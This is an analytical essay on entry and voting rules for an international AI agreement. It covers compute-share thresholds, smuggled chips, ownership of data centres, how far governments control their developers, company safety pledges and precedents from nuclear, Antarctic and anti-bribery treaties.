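An AI group could give a vote to every state that hosted a certain share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, so at most about 18 other states could have 1% each. The world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents (a unit that compares chips with Nvidia's H100) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

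| Share needed for a vote | H100-equivalents, January 2026 | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 million | The United States |
| 10% | 1.5 million | The United States and, on most measures, China |
| 1% | 150,000 | The United States, China and at most 18 others |

No other country meets the 20% threshold, so the United States would have nobody to make an agreement with. The 1% threshold could produce a group of useful size, but it might exclude some rich countries that expect a seat in such bodies. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in high-performance computing, had marginal shares of the world's AI clusters.

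With a 10% threshold, whether China gets a vote depends on how AI compute is measured. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their total performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. In Epoch AI's separate data on large clusters, China had 15% of performance in May 2025. Even that share could be too low, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds.

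Whether China qualifies for a vote could depend on smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had obtained 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 13% of the world's 15 million. Without the smuggled chips, China would have about 9% and fall short. To qualify, China might have to declare chips obtained in breach of American export controls, and the other members would have to reward it with a vote for having them.

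The group could instead look at the largest data centre in each country, since a big site makes it easier to train a very capable model. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. It found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world by computing capacity, had about fourteen times as much.

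A threshold of 1 million at a single site would therefore admit only the United States. China would be close to a threshold of 100,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will bring the site to 104,000 in late December 2026, so China could fail the test in November and pass it by the new year. The members might also disagree about whether it had passed, because Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales, and their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

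Electric power is easier for outsiders to estimate than the number of chips, but using it as the measure would change the result again. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for computing, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger is 18% as large as Colossus 2 by power but 7% as large by computing capacity, because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. China would have reason to argue for counting chips or megawatts, and the United States for counting performance.

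### What a threshold encourages states to build

A state just below a threshold has a reason to build more compute. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a state with 120,000 H100-equivalents could reach 150,000 for about $2.4 billion. If it recovered 80% of the money by renting out the new chips, the vote would cost it less than $500 million.

The Antarctic test also encouraged states to build, but it rewarded research, which the treaty's members wanted more of. A compute threshold in an agreement to limit AI would reward the activity the agreement was meant to restrain. The extra construction would matter less for a group that shared only safety research.

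A threshold set as a share of the world total would also require states to keep building. The total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A state that reached 1% and then stopped would have 0.3% a year later. To keep its vote, it would need another 345,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $27 billion at Horinger's price, though probably less as chips improve.

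A fixed threshold would avoid that problem, but many more states would soon qualify. A state with 50,000 H100-equivalents whose compute grew at the world rate would pass 150,000 in about eleven months. The founders would then have to accept a much larger group or raise the threshold, which newly qualified members would oppose.

### Small users that a threshold misses

More efficient training creates the opposite problem for the threshold, because states that do not qualify become able to do dangerous things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that trend continues, work that takes 150,000 H100-equivalents today will take about 17,000 in two years. The paper acknowledges that models trained at its own limit may be much more capable by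 the time the agreement takes effect.

Even today, a state could break a strict limit with far less compute than it would need for a vote. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A thousand of them would then reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in

10^24 / (1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A state with a thousand H100s has less than a hundredth of what the 1% threshold requires. It would have no vote on the limit, but the members would still need it to comply.

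The count also includes compute that has little to do with frontier AI, which Epoch AI estimates is probably most of the world's AI compute. A country with many data centres that recommend videos could get a vote, while a country with a single, much smaller laboratory working on advanced models could not.

### Whose compute it is

Counting compute by location assumes that the host controls it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activities linked to companies based in a country and activities on its territory, and warns that neither connection shows that the government controls the activity. For example, Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory.

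Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia can admit inspectors or cut off the electricity. Singapore can order the company to drop its customer, and China can put pressure on the developer. All three governments have some power over what the chips do, but if each could count the data centre towards its own threshold, countries' shares would add up to more than 100% of the world total.

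ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that remote access to foreign data centres will give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about half of what China appears to have had at home at the end of 2025. Ownership can also be hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-registered company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Its web of owners may have ties to China.

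For an agreement that relies on inspection, location is probably the best basis for counting compute, because the host state has to let the inspectors in. But it would give private companies influence over who votes, since a developer's choice of where to put its next data centre might decide which government got a seat. Gulf states already offer energy and capital to attract such projects, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and a vote would give them another reason to compete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so counting by owner would often identify the wrong company as well as the wrong country.

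### What compute reveals about intentions

A state with a lot of compute might want economic growth, security or dominance. If the desire for dominance leads states to build more, passing the threshold could be a slightly bad sign. Suppose 90% of exploiters and 60% of cooperators would build enough to qualify. If members initially thought a state was equally likely to be either, learning that it had qualified would raise their estimate that it is an exploiter from 50% to 60%.

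M2 therefore offers little support for a capability test. The test identifies the states whose conduct matters, but members have to use other means to find out what those states want. Members could set the same capability threshold for inspection as for voting. A state that built up its capability to gain a vote would then have to open its data centres to inspectors, which an exploiter has more reason to avoid than other states do.

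Tying both votes and inspections to compute would also make declarations somewhat more reliable. States would exaggerate their compute if it brought only votes, and hide some of it if it brought only inspectors, so combining the two would partly offset these incentives. But a state that cared more about secrecy than about a vote would still report just less than the threshold, so members would need to be able to inspect states below it too.

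### Fixing the date instead

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states no incentive to test a bomb in order to qualify as nuclear-weapon states. It recognises only those that had tested one before 1 January 1967, a date that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons later for other reasons, and the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states.

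The Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused lasting resentment. In 1998, the year India resumed nuclear testing, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". States without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty have not kept their promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

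The Antarctic Treaty combines both methods, because its twelve founders have permanent votes while other members have to qualify for theirs. This arrangement also caused resentment. From 1983, Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against what it saw as an exclusive club. It joined the treaty in 2011, but without a vote.

An AI group could give votes to the states that hosted at least 10% of the world's compute on 1 January 2026. No state could then qualify by building more data centres. If the date were in the future, governments would rush to qualify before it arrived. Epoch AI estimates that buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, so even a year's notice might mostly help states that already had data centres under construction.

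A past cutoff date is harder to apply to compute than to nuclear weapons. Governments announced their first nuclear tests or other countries detected them, but nobody can look up exactly how much compute a country had on a given day. China's share would be about 9% or 13% depending on how the members treated smuggled chips, so they would be negotiating over the evidence as well as the rule.

The list could also become outdated much sooner. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a country with little compute today could matter a lot within five years. If the agreement gave it no prospect of a vote, it would have less reason to accept the limits. Founders could promise to review the list every few years, but states would start building data centres to qualify. Founders could avoid this by giving later votes to states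 that tested models and accepted inspectors, rather than to those with the most chips.

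## When the intentions that matter belong to private developers

Votes based on compute would go to governments, but private companies decide how to use most of the chips. A handful of companies build nearly all frontier AI, and their plans can differ from what their governments want. A government could pass any of the entry tests described so far and still host a developer that breaks the agreement.

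### Willing and able

To predict whether a state will keep a limit on AI training, founders need to know whether its government wants to comply and whether it can make its developers comply. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the government wants to, and a 60% chance that a government that wants to will succeed. The chance that the state complies is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. (All the probabilities in this section's examples are invented.)

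The screening that M2 describes can improve only the first number. Even if the founders became certain of the government's good intentions, the chance of compliance would rise only to 60%. If the government instead improved its control over its developers from 60% to 90%, the chance would rise to 81%.

A government with a 60% chance of success isn't necessarily weak. If a country has five frontier developers and its government has an independent 90% chance of controlling each one, the chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

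The split also changes what a violation shows about a government's intentions. If an unwilling government always breaks the limit, the state in the first example has a 46% chance of violating it. Of those 46 points, 36 come from cases where the government wanted to comply and failed, so there would still be a 78% chance after a violation that the government had meant to comply. An exploiter could therefore let a company cheat and then claim that it had no control. The government's response, such as whether it shut down the training run and let other members see the records, would be better evidence of its intentions than the violation itself.

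### What Washington can make its developers do

The United States showed some of its power over developers on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of two models, Mythos and Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters explained that the company could not check users' nationality in real time.

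Anthropic complied but objected. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. The government later let selected partners use the models and lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

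So the American government can get a leading model withdrawn within hours, even when the company disagrees. But it did this with a power over foreigners' access, and the letter did not stop Anthropic from training models or using them in-house, the activities in which a secret violation of a training limit would happen.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export control law unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order. A Commerce Department official told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A company more willing to go to court might have resisted for longer.

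An executive order the same month set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine frontier models before release. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it without statutory authority. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, which is plausible after what happened to Anthropic in June.

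Other governments would find it hard to rely on a framework they can't read. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could be unable to let an international body test its models, even if it sincerely wanted to.

### When companies ask for more restraint than their government

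Several American developers have publicly asked for stricter limits than their government supports. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. That month, Trump said he wanted to leave regulation where it was. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

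Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones. A company also risks little by asking for a law that has little chance of passing. But a cooperator would ask for a law too. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and a law that binds all of them removes that problem. Founders can't tell from the speeches which explanation is right. They would learn more by seeing whether the companies accepted a specific bill that restricted their next model.

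Governments can also press developers to weaken their safeguards. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A developer's good intentions are therefore only partly reassuring, because its government may be able to punish it for acting on them.

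### What Beijing can make its developers do

China's government has more ways to influence its developers, including the security assessments described earlier. The newsletter techieray reports that amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added duties on AI governance. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip they had wanted.

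Such influence has limits. The Financial Times also reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the attempt failed and delayed the model. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. A government can't make a company do something it lacks the technology for, though this matters less for an agreement that only requires companies to stop doing something.

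Beijing is reportedly interested in restricting foreign access to leading Chinese models, which would be a closer parallel to the American order. If it went ahead, other states would learn that it could hold back companies whose strategy depends on releasing models for anyone to download. They would learn less about its reasons, which might be to prevent misuse, keep its best technology from rivals, or gain something to bargain with.

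China probably has more control over its developers than the United States does, since a Chinese developer has little chance of defeating the central government in court. But outsiders can see much more of what happens in the United States. Anthropic disclosed the June order on the day it arrived and criticised it, and reporters, lawyers and members of Congress then questioned officials about it. If a Chinese regulator ordered a laboratory to stop a training run, or to continue one in secret, other governments might not find out. Founders might therefore want inspections in both countries and a US law that gives the government clearer power to stop training.

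### Whether distillation shows what China's government wants

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

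Both governments have now taken up the dispute. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The companies' conduct is weak evidence of what Beijing would do under an agreement, because a company that is short of chips has a strong commercial reason to copy a rival whatever its government wants. Suppose companies would distil American models 80% of the time if their government were an exploiter and 70% of the time if it were a cooperator. Learning that they had done so would raise the probability that the government is an exploiter from 50% to only about 53%. Americans would probably resist the same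 inference about their own government. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, and few people took the downloads as evidence of Washington's intentions.

The government's response to a documented complaint is better evidence of its intentions. If half of cooperators and a tenth of exploiters would make their companies stop, a refusal to act would raise the probability that the government is an exploiter from 50% to 64%. A refusal still needs careful interpretation because China never agreed to ban distillation, and a government that declines to enforce an American company's terms of service may still enforce a treaty it has signed.

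The agreement's founders have a separate reason to cover distillation. A company that can train on a stronger model's outputs needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so a limit on the size of training runs might not cover it. Members could require developers to report suspicious accounts and governments to investigate them. This would also create a record of whether governments keep their promises about their companies.

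### Promises by the companies themselves

If developers' intentions matter, founders could ask developers to sign. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Four more companies joined later. They were to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025.

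Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for enforcing them. By late 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies, all among the twenty signatories. The Chinese company Zhipu AI was not one of the twelve. The deadline passed with little scrutiny because the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up on the pledges, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Governments and companies had also expected to agree on international risk thresholds in Paris, TVC News reported, but did not. A column in the Deccan Herald argued that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test models and share the results.

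Both states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which leaders agreed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list, with six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open to new signatures. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had been added, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed.

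Signatory developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers more of a company's internal activity than the American order in June did. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could expose a company that broke its promises.

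But the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Only three of the nine companies on the Dutch list (Mistral AI, Cohere and Synthesia) have headquarters in a state that signed. The location of headquarters matters because the companies promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, those authorities are presumably American, and the American government has accepted no duty under the Paris Call to write such standards.

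### Certifying a country's oversight

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose testing how well each state regulates its developers. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, not companies or projects. They model it on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how countries oversee the safety of their airlines.

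To earn a certificate, a state might have to license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Data centre operators could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company. The state's own regulator would deal with the companies, so a foreign inspector would have less opportunity to steal their secrets. A state without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the organization to do so, though the state would still have to impose any penalties itself.

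Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a state only if it bans imports of products that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and bans exports of chips and other inputs to them. Punishing a violator usually requires several governments to decide to act, but under this rule they would have to act together to avoid punishing it. If a very large market left the scheme, however, other states might drop their bans too.

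Certification would help the organization judge whether a state can control its developers, which a test of the state's intentions doesn't measure. If the organization certified 90% of the states that can control their developers and mistakenly certified 20% of those that can't, a certificate would raise the probability of control from 60% to 87%. A certified state that is 90% likely to want to comply would then be about 78% likely to comply.

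Two problems have become more serious since 2023. Programmers now use AI to write so much software that a customs agency could hardly tell which products incorporate a model from an uncertified country. And if the United States and China both failed certification, few countries could do without products from either. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the plan could begin with a few major players, but it would have much less force if they included neither the United States nor China.

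The proposal also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to arise first in private companies and think military arms control will take longer. But an exploiter with a certificate could move a forbidden training run into a military laboratory. Certification therefore works best when the risk comes from a company and the government is honest.

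### The Anti-Bribery Convention as a precedent

States already review how well other states police their companies. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, signed in 1997, more than forty countries have agreed to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Because companies pay the bribes, the members review each other's laws and prosecutions. Examiners from two other countries lead each review and interview prosecutors and business people. The country under review can't block publication of the report.

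Britain's experience shows how the reviews can put pressure on a member. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. Other members criticised the decision and Britain's outdated law, and sent examiners back to Britain in 2008. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. Another country can also punish a company after its own government drops an investigation. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements and agreed to pay $400 million.

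In the BAE case, Britain had the power to investigate but decided that another interest mattered more. The convention forbids members to let economic interests or relations with another state influence a prosecution, and the government cited national security instead. The same could happen with AI, where a government protecting its leading company would have an even stronger security argument.

In 2018, Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky found that foreign companies in Vietnam whose home countries belonged to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention paid fewer bribes after a tougher round of reviews began. But a 2021 study by the same two scholars, with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, found that companies from outside the convention then bribed more. Strict oversight of AI developers could similarly help rivals in countries that stay out, and China has never joined the anti-bribery convention.

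Enforcement has been uneven even among members. In 2022 Transparency International rated only Switzerland and the United States as active enforcers, and in February 2025 Trump paused new American investigations. Each case of foreign bribery does its own damage, so a review that improves a country's record over ten years is useful. But a report published two years after a company trained a dangerous model could be useless, so an AI version would need continuous monitoring as well as periodic reviews.

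### What a company's signature is worth

The obvious objection to collecting developers' signatures is that they do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The Seoul and Paris promises carry no penalties, and even a company that planned to ignore them would gain good publicity by signing.

Companies have also revised their rules under pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, according to Time, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both changes are consistent with a willingness to hold back if competitors did the same, but an outsider relying on the original promises would have misjudged what the companies would do.

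Defenders of company signatures can reply that a developer at least makes promises about its own decisions. A government that promises its laboratories will behave well may know little about their next training run, whereas a chief executive usually knows what the company is planning. Hundreds of employees may know too, and some could report a broken promise. The American companies that signed in Paris also went further than their own government, so outsiders learned something from their signatures that they could not learn from the government's position.

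A company's signature is probably better evidence of what the company intends this year than a diplomat's assurance. But it is weak evidence of what the company will do after a rival pulls ahead or its government changes its mind. Only a state can fine the company or close its data centres, so founders should want both to sign, with the state's law making the company's promise enforceable.

An entry condition could test whether a government can stop its developers' training runs. Each applicant would name its frontier developers, publish the law that lets it stop a training run, and then order a run stopped as a drill while inspectors watched. Stopping a large run for a day would be expensive but bearable. The June order showed by accident how quickly an American company would withdraw a model, and a planned drill could show how quickly developers in both countries would stop training. The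 drill would not reveal a developer that the government had kept off its list, so members would still need chip records to look for one.
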